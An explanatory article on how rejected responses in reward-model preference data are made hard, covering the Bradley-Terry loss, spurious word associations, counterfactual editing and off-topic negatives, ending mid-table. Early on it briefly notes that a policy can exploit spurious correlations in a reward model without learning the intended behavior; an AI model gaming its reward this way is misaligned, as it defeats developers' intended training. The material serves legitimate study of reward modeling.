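# Hard negatives in preference data: off-topic rejected responses and spurious word associations in reward-model training sets

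## What is a preference pair, and what makes a rejected response a hard one?

Developers train AI chat assistants partly on comparisons between answers. A person or a program compares two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The prompt and its two responses form a *preference pair*, in which the better response is labeled "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". Some rejected responses are so poor that hardly any model would pick them. A *hard negative* is a rejected response that looks good enough that a model is likely to prefer it.

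Developers can use preference pairs to train a *reward model*, which scores responses to prompts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual design, in which developers add a small linear layer on top of an existing language model. That layer turns the model's internal state at the end of the response into a single number, the score. Training then adjusts the whole network so that chosen responses score above rejected ones. The *margin* is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. A positive margin means that the reward model ranks the two responses in the right order.

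Developers use the finished reward model to train or steer another language model, the *policy*. The simplest method is *best-of-N*, which samples N responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Developers also use reward models to clean data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), for example, used one to filter public preference datasets. A reward model's mistakes affect the results of all these uses. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes how a policy can optimize for spurious correlations in the reward model and never learn the intended behavior.

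Two alternatives to scoring reward models come up often. A *judge model* is a language model that reads a prompt and its candidate responses and writes which is better, often after a short explanation. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

### One prompt and three ways to lose

Here are a chosen response and three candidates for the rejected response to the prompt "Why does the Moon have phases, and how often do they repeat?"

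| Response | Text |
|---|---|
| Chosen | The Sun always lights one half of the Moon. As the Moon circles Earth, we see more or less of the lit half. The phases repeat about every 29.5 days. |
| Rejected: answers an unrelated question | Hold the knife at about 20 degrees to the stone and draw the blade across in even strokes. |
| Rejected: answers a similar question | A lunar eclipse happens when Earth passes between the Sun and the Moon and its shadow falls on the Moon. |
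| Rejected: one wrong fact | The Sun always lights one half of the Moon. As the Moon circles Earth, we see more or less of the lit half. The phases repeat about every 27.3 days. |

A program that only checked for the word "Moon" could reject the knife answer. The eclipse answer would pass that check. It is true and well written, and its only fault is that it doesn't address the question. The last response gets only one number wrong, and 27.3 days is plausible because it is how long the Moon takes to circle Earth relative to the stars. To reject this response, a reader has to know the difference between that period and the cycle of phases.

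All three pairs have the same form in the training set, with one response marked chosen and the other rejected, and no note of what was wrong. What a reward model learns from each pair depends on the loss, the quantity that training minimizes.

### The Bradley-Terry loss and the weight of a pair

The standard loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests. It gives every item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Now write each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward model's score, and divide top and bottom by the chosen response's strength. The probability that the chosen response wins becomes

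$$P(\text{chosen wins}) = \frac{e^{r_c}}{e^{r_c}+e^{r_r}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_c-r_r)}} = \sigma(m),$$

where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the two scores, $m = r_c - r_r$ is the margin, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. That amounts to minimizing, averaged over all pairs,

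$$L = -\log \sigma(m) = \log(1+e^{-m}).$$

How hard does a single pair pull on the model? Differentiating the loss with respect to the margin gives

$$\frac{dL}{dm} = -\frac{e^{-m}}{1+e^{-m}} = -\sigma(-m).$$

By the chain rule, the pair's gradient (the direction and size of its change to the model's parameters) is $\sigma(-m)$ times the direction that widens the margin fastest. So $\sigma(-m)$ acts as the pair's weight in training. It equals $1-\sigma(m)$, the probability the reward model currently gives to the rejected response being preferred.

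| Margin | Probability that the chosen response wins | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |

A pair that the model already gets right by a wide margin teaches it almost nothing. A pair that it has backwards by 2 points carries about 130 times the weight of a pair that it has right by 5. In a dataset of 1,000 pairs, with 950 at a margin of 5 and 50 at a margin of 0.2, the 50 close pairs supply about 78% of the total weight. The knife answer probably reaches a wide margin early in training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), an account of how one family of models was trained, reports using a stronger language model to write the rejected responses because the two responses in each pair would otherwise be too easy to tell apart.

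The same weight appears in DPO. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that a policy can serve as a reward model if a response's score is defined as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi$ is the probability the policy gives the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a fixed reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the policy near that reference. With these scores in the Bradley-Terry loss, the gradient again includes the factor $\sigma(-m)$. Rafailov's team found that the language model could degenerate when they left this factor out.

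There is a complication, and it matters most for pairs like the one with the wrong number. The weight is only one of two factors in the size of an update. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, worked out the other. At the final scoring layer the size of the gradient is exactly

$$\sigma(-m)\cdot\lVert h_c-h_r\rVert,$$

where $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the network's internal representations of the two responses. For the rest of the network they derive an upper bound of the same form. Two responses that differ in one number tend to have nearly the same representation, so their gradients nearly cancel. The pair then gets a weak update even when the model has it the wrong way round.

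Xie and colleagues confirmed this by measurement. Among pairs with almost equal prediction error, the gradient grew steadily with the distance between the representations. On RewardBench, a common test set for reward models, the reasoning pairs had both the smallest distances and the smallest gradients. Dividing each pair's loss by its distance (suitably scaled) raised accuracy on that category by more than 5%. A near-identical hard pair therefore isn't necessarily worth more than an easy one, because the plain loss may multiply its large weight by a very small number.

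### Only differences within a prompt count

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding any constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt therefore leaves every predicted preference unchanged, as Zhao (2026) proves briefly in *From Approximation to Emergence*. A score of 3 has no meaning by itself, and a 3 on one prompt need not mean the same as a 3 on another. A quality that both responses have equally adds nothing to the difference, so if the two explanations of the Moon's phases are equally polite, the pair provides no information about whether politeness is preferred.

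Any difference between the two responses can lower the loss. Suppose a reward model can detect only whether a response contains a bulleted list, and gives responses with a list $w$ points and all others zero. Suppose also that when only one response in a pair has a list, that response is the chosen one 80% of the time. The average loss on those pairs is lowest when $\sigma(w) = 0.8$, which means $w = \log 4$, or about 1.39. This value lowers the loss from 0.69, the level of pure guessing, to 0.50, whether or not lists make answers better.

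Real reward models can process far more than lists, but training still rewards them for using any feature that predicts the chosen response. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a reward model that learns to exploit surface cues in Skywork-Reward-Preference, a widely used public dataset, because the cues predict the chosen response in that dataset. Such a link between a surface feature and the label is a spurious association. The optimization is working correctly when the model learns one, because the loss rewards it like any other regularity.

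This is why it matters how the rejected response is made. The knife answer differs from the chosen one in topic, vocabulary, length and whether it answers the question, and a model can use any of these to tell them apart. Once it does, the margin is wide and the weight is close to zero, so the pair does little more to teach the model about the Moon. Zhao expects the same of whole datasets, which may teach coarse preferences about format or refusals but not subtle truthfulness if all the rejected responses are obviously bad. In the wrong-number pair, the model can only learn from whether the number is correct, because the responses differ in nothing else.

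### Hard for whom?

The phrase "hard negative" is older than reward models. Researchers who trained programs to detect objects in images already spoke of "hard negative mining", an idea that *Bootstrapping Face Detection with Hard Negative Examples* (2016) credits to Sung and Poggio. The idea then spread to systems that learn by pulling similar items together and pushing dissimilar ones apart. *FaceNet* (2015), a face-recognition system, learned from triplets of photographs, two of one person and one of somebody else. In most possible triplets, it already placed the two matching photographs closer together and could learn nothing from those, so choosing hard triplets was crucial. *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (Robinson, Chuang and colleagues, 2020), which deals with one branch of this approach, defines hard negatives as points that are difficult to distinguish from an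 "anchor", the item they are compared with.

Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, applied the idea to preference data but changed how hardness is measured. They considered it impractical to get good representations of whole responses in this setting, so they defined hard responses as those whose reward scores are close to the preferred response's. Other work uses "hard" differently, and the word has at least three meanings in the literature.

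Hardness can also be defined by how a particular model performs on a pair. A pair is hard for a reward model if the margin is small or negative. For a judge model, hardness can be measured by how often the model judges the pair correctly over repeated attempts. *RightDiff* (2026) took 5,000 "boundary" pairs, which its model judged correctly in 2 to 6 out of 8 attempts, and set them aside for reinforcement learning. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) ranks pairs by the gap between a model's own DPO scores for the two responses and trains on a selected tenth of the data. Hardness in this sense depends on both the pair and the model, so a pair that is hard at the start of training may be easy by the end, and may never be hard for a stronger model.

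A preference pair can be hard for people to judge. Preference labels record judgments, and two reasonable annotators may disagree, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found real disagreement over which response was better in about 39% of the pairs in one dataset, MultiPref, and 24% in another, HelpSteer2. Most of it came from things like response style or a vague prompt. People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days. They picked the same side 73.9% of the time when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better", though the second figure rests on only 29 comparisons.

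A pair can be hard because the two responses are **close in quality**, with the rejected one only slightly worse. Repeat judgments suggest that people find such pairs harder to judge, as one would expect, but the link can be weak. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested it on HelpSteer3, a dataset where annotators also rate how strong their preference is. A held-out annotator agreed with the others only 3.65 percentage points more often when their preference was strong than when it was weak.

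A pair can be hard in one of these senses but not in another. It can be hard for people and easy for a model, at least if ease means confidence. Zhang's team looked at a large public reward model from the Skywork series on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. On average, the model assigned its favored response a 0.76 chance of winning, compared with 0.84 on pairs where the annotators agreed on a winner. A pair can also be hard for a model even when the responses differ widely in quality. Xie and colleagues give the example of two almost identical pieces of code, one of which has a logical error that makes it useless.

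A rejected response can be close to the chosen one in wording without being close in quality. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) made hard negatives by keeping most of a text's wording but reversing its stance. Their word overlap with the original was 0.70 on a standard measure, compared with 0.12 for easy negatives. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a test of how well models judge the work of AI agents, created some of its rejected examples in a similar way, by making a small edit to a top-scoring attempt that broke one requirement but kept the style plausible.

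A margin near zero may mean that the rejected response has one serious but well-hidden error, that it is about as good as the chosen response, or that the pair is mislabeled, so selecting pairs by margin mixes these cases. Robinson and colleagues ran into the same problem earlier in contrastive learning, where the negatives closest to the anchor are also the most likely not to be true negatives.

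## How are rejected responses made by editing or rephrasing a good answer?

Someone who makes a rejected response by worsening a good answer knows what is wrong with it, which they wouldn't know if the two answers had been written independently. Editing also keeps the topic and most of the wording the same in both responses. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) make this their main argument for small edits in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, because the more ways two responses differ, the harder it is to tell which difference determined the label.

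### Edits that lower quality and edits that shouldn't

Changing 29.5 days to 27.3 in the answer about the Moon's phases should lower the reward model's score. Rewording the original sentence as "You see the same phase again after about 29.5 days" should leave the score about the same.

Editing a good answer to make it worse produces a rejected response. Rephrasing alone can't, because neither version is worse than the other. Developers use rephrasing to test whether a reward model reacts to style, as in the benchmark RM-Bench, or to vary the wording of both responses in an existing pair.

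In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) describe edits that change the correct label as a remedy for models that overlook important changes, and edits that preserve it as a remedy for models that react to unimportant ones. A reward model can have both faults at once, and the training method Crome uses both kinds of edit.

### People as editors

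The practice is older than preference data for chat assistants. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowdworkers to edit film reviews so that the verdict was reversed. The edited review had to fit the new verdict, stay coherent, and contain no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst ever" to "wildest ever" in the description of a scene, and 3 stars out of 10 to 8. The researchers read every edited review and rejected about 2%. An edit took about five minutes in pilots, and workers earned 65 cents for each one.

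The aim was to break spurious associations. In the original reviews, "romantic" was associated with praise and "horror" with criticism. Editors had no reason to change a film's genre, so after editing, each genre word appeared in both positive and negative reviews. A simple word-based classifier trained on 1,700 original reviews got 80.0% of original reviews right but only 51.0% of edited ones, about the same as guessing. Training on 3,400 reviews, half of them edited, raised those figures to 83.7% and 87.3%. Training on 3,400 original reviews raised accuracy on edited ones to only 54.3%. A preference pair made by editing has some of this balance, because words that appear in both responses tend to cancel out in the difference between their rewards.

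A text rarely has one obvious smallest edit. Kaushik and colleagues gave each review to two workers to edit, and the places the two changed overlapped by only about 25%.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, used the same kind of editing to build tests. An expert takes an item from an existing test and makes small changes that usually change the correct answer. For example, one item pairs two photographs with a true sentence about two dogs face to face. Changing "two" to "three", or the dogs to cats, makes the sentence false. The edited items form a *contrast set* around the original, and a model passes only if it gets every item in the set right. Across ten datasets, models did worse on the edited items than on the originals, by up to 25%.

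Gardner and colleagues wanted the people who had built a dataset to edit its items into contrast sets, since they know best what it should test. They didn't use models to make the edits, so that the edits wouldn't focus on any one model's weaknesses. They also doubted that automatic rules could make the edits, because reliably changing the correct answer usually takes a system that can already perform the task. Making about 1,000 edited items took roughly a person-week, though this varied a lot between datasets. Although a contrast set can expose a failure, passing one doesn't prove that a model has the skill, because no editor covers every possible change.

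Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, wrote 46 preference pairs by hand for the Manual subset of LLMBar, their test of judge models. One prompt asks what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The chosen response is one sentence about an independence referendum. The rejected response is a long paragraph on Catalonia's language, economy and independence movement that leaves out the vote. In another pair, the prompt asks for a concrete science project, and the rejected response is a polished plan for a time machine.

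The two responses in each pair share little wording, so these aren't minimal edits. The writers gave the losing response the length and polish that judges tend to like, so those cues favor the wrong answer. To keep only difficult pairs, the team ran four ChatGPT-based judges on each candidate pair, with the responses in both orders, and dropped the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. They then checked the remaining pairs themselves. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 chose correctly on 75.0% of the Manual pairs. It reached 84.8% when the prompt included general rules and GPT-4 first wrote its own answer for reference. The filter favors pairs that ChatGPT in particular gets wrong, which is the drawback Gardner and colleagues wanted to avoid.

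### Models that write errors on purpose

Training a reward model can take tens of thousands of pairs, too many to edit carefully by hand, so developers have language models write the errors. Meta did this in 2024 for the version of Llama 3 that takes images as input. A language model inserted small but meaningful errors into good training answers, such as a different object, a changed attribute or a calculation error. The original answer became the chosen response and the edited one the rejected response. For the reward model, Meta also altered numbers and other details that came from the image. A sentence with a wrong number can still read well, so the reward model has to use the image to find the error.

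Subtle errors are hard to write. Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-4 for responses that looked correct but weren't really helpful, and most of the responses were either correct or obviously wrong. When asked to explain why 4/16 equals 1/4, for example, GPT-4 wrote that the number 4 was playing hide and seek in the fraction. Only 47 pairs made this way passed the filter and the manual check.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, therefore didn't assume that such a request had worked. They built the factuality part of their benchmark in these steps:

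1. Various models answer each prompt normally. They also answer it with an added system prompt, a standing instruction, that asks for subtle factual errors.
2. GPT-4o labels every answer accurate or inaccurate, whichever way it came about.
3. One accurate answer becomes the chosen response, and three inaccurate ones become the rejected responses.
4. Claude Sonnet 3.7 picks the most accurate of the four. If its pick differs from GPT-4o's, the whole item goes.

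The last step removed about 30% of the items. The model writes a whole new answer with an error in it instead of editing the chosen response, so the wording, length and order can all differ. Requiring two judges to agree protects against wrong labels, but it probably also removes some of the hardest items, where one judge missed a subtle error.

### Minimal edits to a top-scoring attempt

*Aligning Agents via Planning* combines several of these methods in one benchmark, Plan-RewardBench. Each pair compares two whole attempts at a task by an AI agent, including the agent's messages, its tool calls and the tools' replies. About 70% of the attempts come from ordinary runs by different models, including their natural mistakes. Fixed rules produced another 8%, for instance by dropping a budget limit, swapping one name for a similar one or repeating a failed tool call. Language models made the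 other 22% through minimal edits.

In a minimal edit, the editing model may change only the agent's visible text and must leave every tool call and reply as it was. The one fault it introduces might be a plan that ignores a changed requirement. The builders throw out an edited attempt in three cases:

- The new text contradicts a tool's reply in a way nobody intended.
- The edit has changed what the user asked for.
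- The formatting or length makes the loser easy to spot.

Three judge models then score each attempt from 1 to 5, and the median is the final score. A second review follows if the scores differ by 2 points or more, the judges disagree about a serious failure, or candidates tie. Cases that are still unclear are discarded. Another round of judging compares the two attempts directly, and the pair is kept only if the result matches the label. The judges are different models from the ones that generated the attempts.

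Two annotators independently chose the better attempt in each pair from a sample of 291. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.71 for complex planning to 0.86 for safety refusals.

### One edit from start to finish

The same steps work on a short answer. Suppose the answer about the Moon ends with one more fact:

> The Sun always lights one half of the Moon. As the Moon circles Earth, we see different amounts of the lit half. The phases repeat about every 29.5 days, or about 12.4 times a year.

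The planned fault is a wrong period for the phases. Here are three attempts at the last sentence:

| Edited last sentence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The phases repeat about once a month, which makes about 12.4 cycles a year. | Discard: vaguer, but still true |
| The phases repeat about every 27.3 days, which makes about 12.4 cycles a year. | Discard: the two numbers contradict each other |
| The phases repeat about every 27.3 days, which makes about 13.4 cycles a year. | Keep, if it passes the checks |

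The "once a month" edit shows why a dataset builder has to check that the edited response is worse. Labeling that response "rejected" would teach a reward model to prefer decimals, or teach it nothing useful. Changing a single number does make the answer false, but a reader who knows no astronomy can find the error by dividing 365 by 27.3. Changing the second number to match removes that clue, so the smallest usable edit here changes two numbers.

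To confirm that the last version is worse, the builder checks the figure of 27.3 days against a reference work or has two judges check it separately. The prompt asked how often the phases repeat, so the error affects the answer itself.

The next step is to check that nothing else changed. Here, a word-by-word comparison shows that two numbers were replaced and the length stayed at 37 words. For longer answers where the edit changes whole sentences, a judge model can do this check. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tested three ways of adding or removing a single property in 50 response pairs. Two judge models scored each rewrite from 1 to 10 on whether it changed the target property and preserved the rest. One of them, GPT-5-mini, had also written the rewrites, so the second judge served as a check on the first.

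### How an edit gives itself away

The contradiction in the second attempt is an editing trace, a feature left behind by the edit that is unrelated to the intended fault. A change of style or a shorter text can also be an editing trace. If every rejected response in a dataset has been edited, any sign of editing predicts the label.

Careful human editors leave traces too. Kaushik and colleagues trained the language model BERT to tell edited film reviews from original ones, and it was right 77.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing. If a reward model could pick out the edited response in 77.3% of pairs, that cue alone would lower the average loss from 0.69 to about 0.54, by the formula for the bulleted-list example. BERT did only about as well as always giving the most common answer on the same project's sentence pairs, which are much shorter and so give an editor fewer chances to leave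 a trace.

Language models make unrequested changes when they rewrite text. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, asked GPT-4o to reverse the sentiment of a text and change nothing else, but it nearly always fixed the typos as well. They also had responses from a public preference dataset rewritten to the opposite sentiment and then back again. The reward model ArmoRM gave the twice-rewritten responses a noticeably different spread of scores from the originals, even though the sentiment was the same. Reward models can evidently respond to a rewrite's accidental changes.

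The factuality pairs in *RewardBench 2* provide similar evidence. Malik and colleagues tried drawing the rejected answers only from mistakes that models made naturally, only from mistakes that models were told to make, or from both. Natural mistakes were the hardest for reward models, which they take as a sign that reward models are good at detecting requested errors. The comparison can't show what the reward models detected, though, because requested errors may be more blatant, or the instruction may have changed the style of the whole answer. Using only natural mistakes would have left too few items, so the benchmark combines 213 natural cases with 269 requested ones.

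Repeating the same kind of edit causes a related problem. Joshi and He used pairs of sentences where a model has to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. People had edited one sentence in each pair to change the right answer. Joshi and He trained one model on examples where the editors had only inserted words, and another on the same number of ordinary examples. The first model scored higher than the second on new insertions (79.3% against 74.9%) but lower on edits that added or removed a negation (55.0% against 69.3%). Training on insertions had apparently taught the first model to neglect other differences that matter.

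They also derived this effect in a simple linear model where real and spurious signals both predict the label, and editors change only some of the real ones. The model then treats the unedited real signals as spurious. If the edited signals account for less than about 77% of the total real signal (measured by the squared size of its mean), training with the edits gives a larger error than training without them. Similarly, if every rejected response in a preference dataset has a wrong number, a reward model trained on it might learn to check little besides numbers.

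Edits can even strengthen an existing cue. The human editors often created contradictions by adding words like "not", which were already associated with contradictions in the original data. Joshi and He found that models trained on the edited data were less accurate on sentences that contained a negation but no contradiction (49.6%, compared with 57.5% for models trained on ordinary data).

### Balancing out the trace

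BERT could often identify the edited film reviews, but this didn't help it predict their sentiment, because the workers had edited in both directions and edited reviews were as likely to be positive as negative. Preference data can have the same balance if half the pairs are made by worsening a good answer and half by improving a poor one.

D'Oosterlinck's team edits answers only to improve them. The model they want to train writes an answer, which becomes the rejected response, and a stronger model revises it as little as possible to produce the chosen one. In their example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct miscounts the Paris restaurants in a table as two, and GPT-4-turbo corrects the number to three but also adds a passage about Paris as a culinary capital. That passage is a trace of the editing too, this time in the chosen response.

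How minimal are such revisions? The team measured the share of distinct words that the two responses have in common:

| How the pair came about | Average word overlap |
|---|---|
| Stronger model revises the answer | 43% |
| A judge picks between two answers from the same model | 39% |
| Stronger model writes its own answer | 24% |
| A judge picks between answers from other models | 18% |

Revising an answer keeps much more of its wording than starting over, but only slightly more than sampling the same model twice. The edited Moon answer shares 87% of its words with the original. Combining edits that improve answers with edits that worsen them also works only if both kinds leave similar traces. If a model adds enthusiasm when it improves an answer but not when it worsens one, enthusiasm will still predict which response is preferred.

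Another remedy is to put both responses through the same rewriter. Reber and colleagues do this to measure what a reward model responds to. Suppose cheerfulness adds 1 point to the score and typos subtract half a point. A gloomy response with typos scores −0.5. GPT-4o makes it cheerful but also fixes the typos, so the rewrite scores 1. The difference of 1.5 overstates the effect of cheerfulness. If GPT-4o then makes the rewrite gloomy again, the typos stay fixed and the score is 0. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct difference of 1.

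The proof that this works assumes that the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the property under study. The method is for measuring reward models, but the same idea should also work for making preference pairs. A dataset builder could have one model rephrase the good answer and also write the bad version, so that both have its style. The first assumption is the doubtful one here, because a model may write differently when it has to hide an error.

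Matching length is simpler. In Plan-RewardBench, the chosen and rejected attempts have nearly equal average lengths in most categories, for example 1,363 and 1,358 tokens (words or pieces of words) in tasks where no tool is useful or the needed one is missing. Safety refusals are the exception, where chosen attempts average 1,219 tokens and rejected ones 2,233. Declining a harmful request usually takes fewer words than carrying it out, so this difference comes partly from the behavior itself, and padding the refusals to remove it would introduce a new trace.

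These steps don't help if all the edits are of one kind. Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples and added one type of edit at a time. Accuracy on a different dataset rose as the number of types increased.

### Cost, realism and control

| Method | Cost | Realism | Control over what differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person edits the answer | A few minutes of work per item | High if the editor knows the subject | High |
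| A model writes a wrong answer on request | Low, plus checking | Mixed, since reward models find these errors easier than natural ones | Low |
| A model makes a minimal edit | Low, plus checking | Natural wording around an artificial error | High if the checks work |
| Fixed rules insert an error | Almost nothing | Low, because the same patterns recur | Very high |
| A model makes a mistake by itself | Many samples, plus checking | Highest | Lowest |

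Editing an answer involves a trade-off between control and realism. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue that minimal edits produce simplistic changes, so they let a model rewrite more freely. The resulting texts were more natural and varied, and in some settings they trained better sentiment classifiers than hand-edited data did. Free rewriting may suit sentiment data well because a review can change in many places and still have one clear verdict. But in a factual answer, each additional change could introduce an unintended error.

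Checking is a large part of the cost when models do the editing. *Aligning Agents via Planning* estimates the number of judge calls as

$$C \approx S\,(N J + P J_{\text{post}}),$$

where $S$ is the number of tasks, $N$ the number of candidate attempts per task, $J$ the number of judges that score each one, $P$ the number of pairs per task and $J_{\text{post}}$ the number of judges in the final comparison. With 10 candidates, 3 judges, 5 pairs and 1 final judge, each task needs 35 calls, so 1,000 tasks need 35,000. Minimal edits keep $N$ small, because they start from attempts that have already scored well and don't require a new run of the agent. Even so, the builders took most of their attempts from ordinary runs, to keep the mix of mistakes realistic. They also left the rarer categories small, because filling them up tended to produce negatives with telltale artifacts.

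## How are off-topic rejected responses made, and when are they easy to dismiss?

A dataset builder can create a rejected response without degrading a good one. The builder changes the question, has a model answer the new question as well as it can, and pairs that answer with the original question. The answer can be true, like the eclipse answer in the Moon example, and still be the rejected response because it doesn't answer the original question.

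Changing the question avoids the trouble GPT-4 had with writing subtle errors for LLMBar. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that asking strong models for such errors didn't work there either. With a changed question, the model only has to write a good answer, which its developers trained it to do.

In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches by training a judge model on each kind of pair and testing it on RewardBench. The model scored 75.4% before training, 80.7% after training on pairs where the rejected answer was deliberately bad, and 83.8% after training on pairs where it was a good answer to a different question.

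### Rewriting the prompt

Zeng and colleagues used this recipe for GPTInst, a subset of 92 pairs in LLMBar:

1. GPT-4 reads a prompt and writes a new one. The new prompt has to be highly relevant to the old one but different. Its correct answer should look as much as possible like a correct answer to the old prompt, and yet be wrong for it.
2. ChatGPT answers the new prompt. This answer becomes the rejected response.
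3. The chosen response answers the original prompt. It comes from a much weaker model, a LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, or from the dataset that supplied the prompt.
4. The pair goes through the same ChatGPT filter and manual check as the handwritten pairs in the Manual subset.

One original prompt is a question about the meaning of "smaller fish to fry". GPT-4 changed "smaller" to "bigger". ChatGPT's answer to the changed prompt, the rejected response, correctly explains that people with bigger fish to fry have more important things to do. The chosen response explains "smaller fish to fry" as putting small, simple tasks ahead of complicated ones. A judge model that leans toward familiar facts will pick the explanation of the well-known idiom. Some people might pick it too, if they think the user misremembered the saying.

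Rewriting takes a capable model. When Zeng's team tried ChatGPT for the first step, it failed almost every time. GPT-4 succeeded but was repetitive, usually swapping one phrase for a related one. For example, it turned a question about starting a conversation with a stranger into one about politely ending it.

### Finding a neighbor

LLMBar's Neighbor subset, with 134 pairs, needs no rewriting. Here the builders search the dataset for an existing prompt that is close to the original, but not too close:

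$$x' = \underset{x'' \in D,\ \text{sim}(x,\,x'') < \varepsilon}{\arg\max}\ \text{sim}(x, x'')$$

Here, $x$ is the original prompt, $D$ is the dataset it comes from, and sim is the similarity between two prompts, measured with a model that turns sentences into vectors. The search excludes every prompt whose similarity to $x$ is at or above the threshold $\varepsilon$ and returns the most similar one that remains. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and three candidates have similarities of 0.96, 0.84 and 0.30. The candidate at 0.96 is probably a paraphrase, so its answer might also be right for the original prompt. The search returns the one at 0.84.

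For a prompt about the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4, the search found a prompt about how to calculate a cube's surface area in general. The dataset's answer to that second prompt became the rejected response. It is a short explanation that ends in the formula $6s^2$ and never gives the number for this cube. LLaMA incorrectly answered 144 to the original prompt, so the builders corrected the answer to 96, and the chosen response is just that number.

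### Why the stronger model writes the losing answer

LLaMA wrote the chosen responses in Neighbor. The rejected ones came from whoever wrote the dataset's own answers: ChatGPT, an earlier OpenAI model called text-davinci-003, or people. As in the Manual pairs, the builders wanted the wrong answer to be more polished, so they used the stronger writer for the rejected responses.

The same arrangement is useful in training data, where the stronger model's answer is usually preferred. According to *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 wrote most of the preferred responses in the data used to train many judge models, and those judges seem to have learned to favor its habits, such as long answers. Including pairs in which the stronger model's answer is the rejected one works against that association.

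To keep its pairs from being too easy, *Nemotron-Cascade* follows the same plan, using two versions of one model. DeepSeek-V3 rewrites the prompt and writes the chosen response to the original prompt. The newer DeepSeek-V3-0324 answers the rewritten prompt, and that answer is the rejected response. The developers chose this combination after trying several.

In a dataset made entirely this way, the stronger model's style predicts the rejected response, so a reward model could score well by penalizing polished writing. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their pairs introduce a bias in the opposite direction, and they recommend using them only alongside other preference data. The training set for Nemotron-Cascade's reward model is a mixture of this kind. About 46,000 of its 82,000 pairs come from the public datasets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which leaves roughly 36,000 that the developers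 generated.

Another way to avoid the problem is to have one model write both responses, as Wang and colleagues do. They also give the model the chosen response when it writes the rejected one, so it can match the layout. Neither response has the advantage of coming from a more capable model, but the rejected response isn't more attractive than the chosen one either.

### Training a judge without human labels

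Wang's team used these pairs to train a judge model without any human preference labels. They started with 20,582 reasoning prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and made a pair from each. A model wrote 15 judgments of every pair. The team kept one judgment that agreed with the intended label, and discarded the pair if none did. They trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the kept judgments, used the trained model to judge the pairs again, and repeated the process for five rounds.

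This filter does the opposite of LLMBar's, which removed pairs that judges got right. It drops a pair if the judge gets it wrong 15 times in a row, which removes some mislabeled pairs but also some of the hardest correctly labeled ones. If the judge has a 10% chance of being right on each try, the pair survives with probability $1 - 0.9^{15}$, or 79%. At a 1% chance, it survives only 14% of the time.

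The filter doesn't reliably catch ties. When two responses are equally good and the judge is effectively picking at random, at least one of its 15 verdicts will almost certainly match the label. The paper's own example looks like a tie. The prompt is "difference in percentage between 16200 and 12000", and both responses arrive at 35% by the same steps. The chosen response calls this a "percentage difference" and the rejected one a "percentage increase". In the judgment that passed the filter, the judge ranks the chosen response higher and gives as its reason that the term is more specific. Training on this judgment teaches the judge to justify a distinction that doesn't matter to the user.

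Even so, the judge's RewardBench score rose from 75.4% to 88.3% over the five rounds. A judge trained the same way on human labels from HelpSteer2 peaked at 87.0%. The gain depended on the choice of prompts. In a one-round comparison, pairs made from coding prompts instead of reasoning prompts raised the score only to 79.4%.

### How far off topic?

Suppose the prompt about the Moon now includes a length limit: "Why does the Moon have phases, and how often do they repeat? Answer in two sentences." The table below shows a chosen response and three rejected ones that vary in how closely they relate to the prompt. The last column lists which of the prompt's main words (Moon, phases, repeat) each response contains.

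| Response | Text | Shared words |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | The Sun lights half of the Moon, and we see more or less of that half as the Moon circles Earth. The phases repeat about every 29.5 days. | All three |
| Answers a random prompt | Hold the knife at about 20 degrees to the stone and draw the blade across in even strokes. | None |
| Answers a neighboring prompt | The Moon's phases always repeat in the same order. New moon comes first, then first quarter, full moon and last quarter. | All three |
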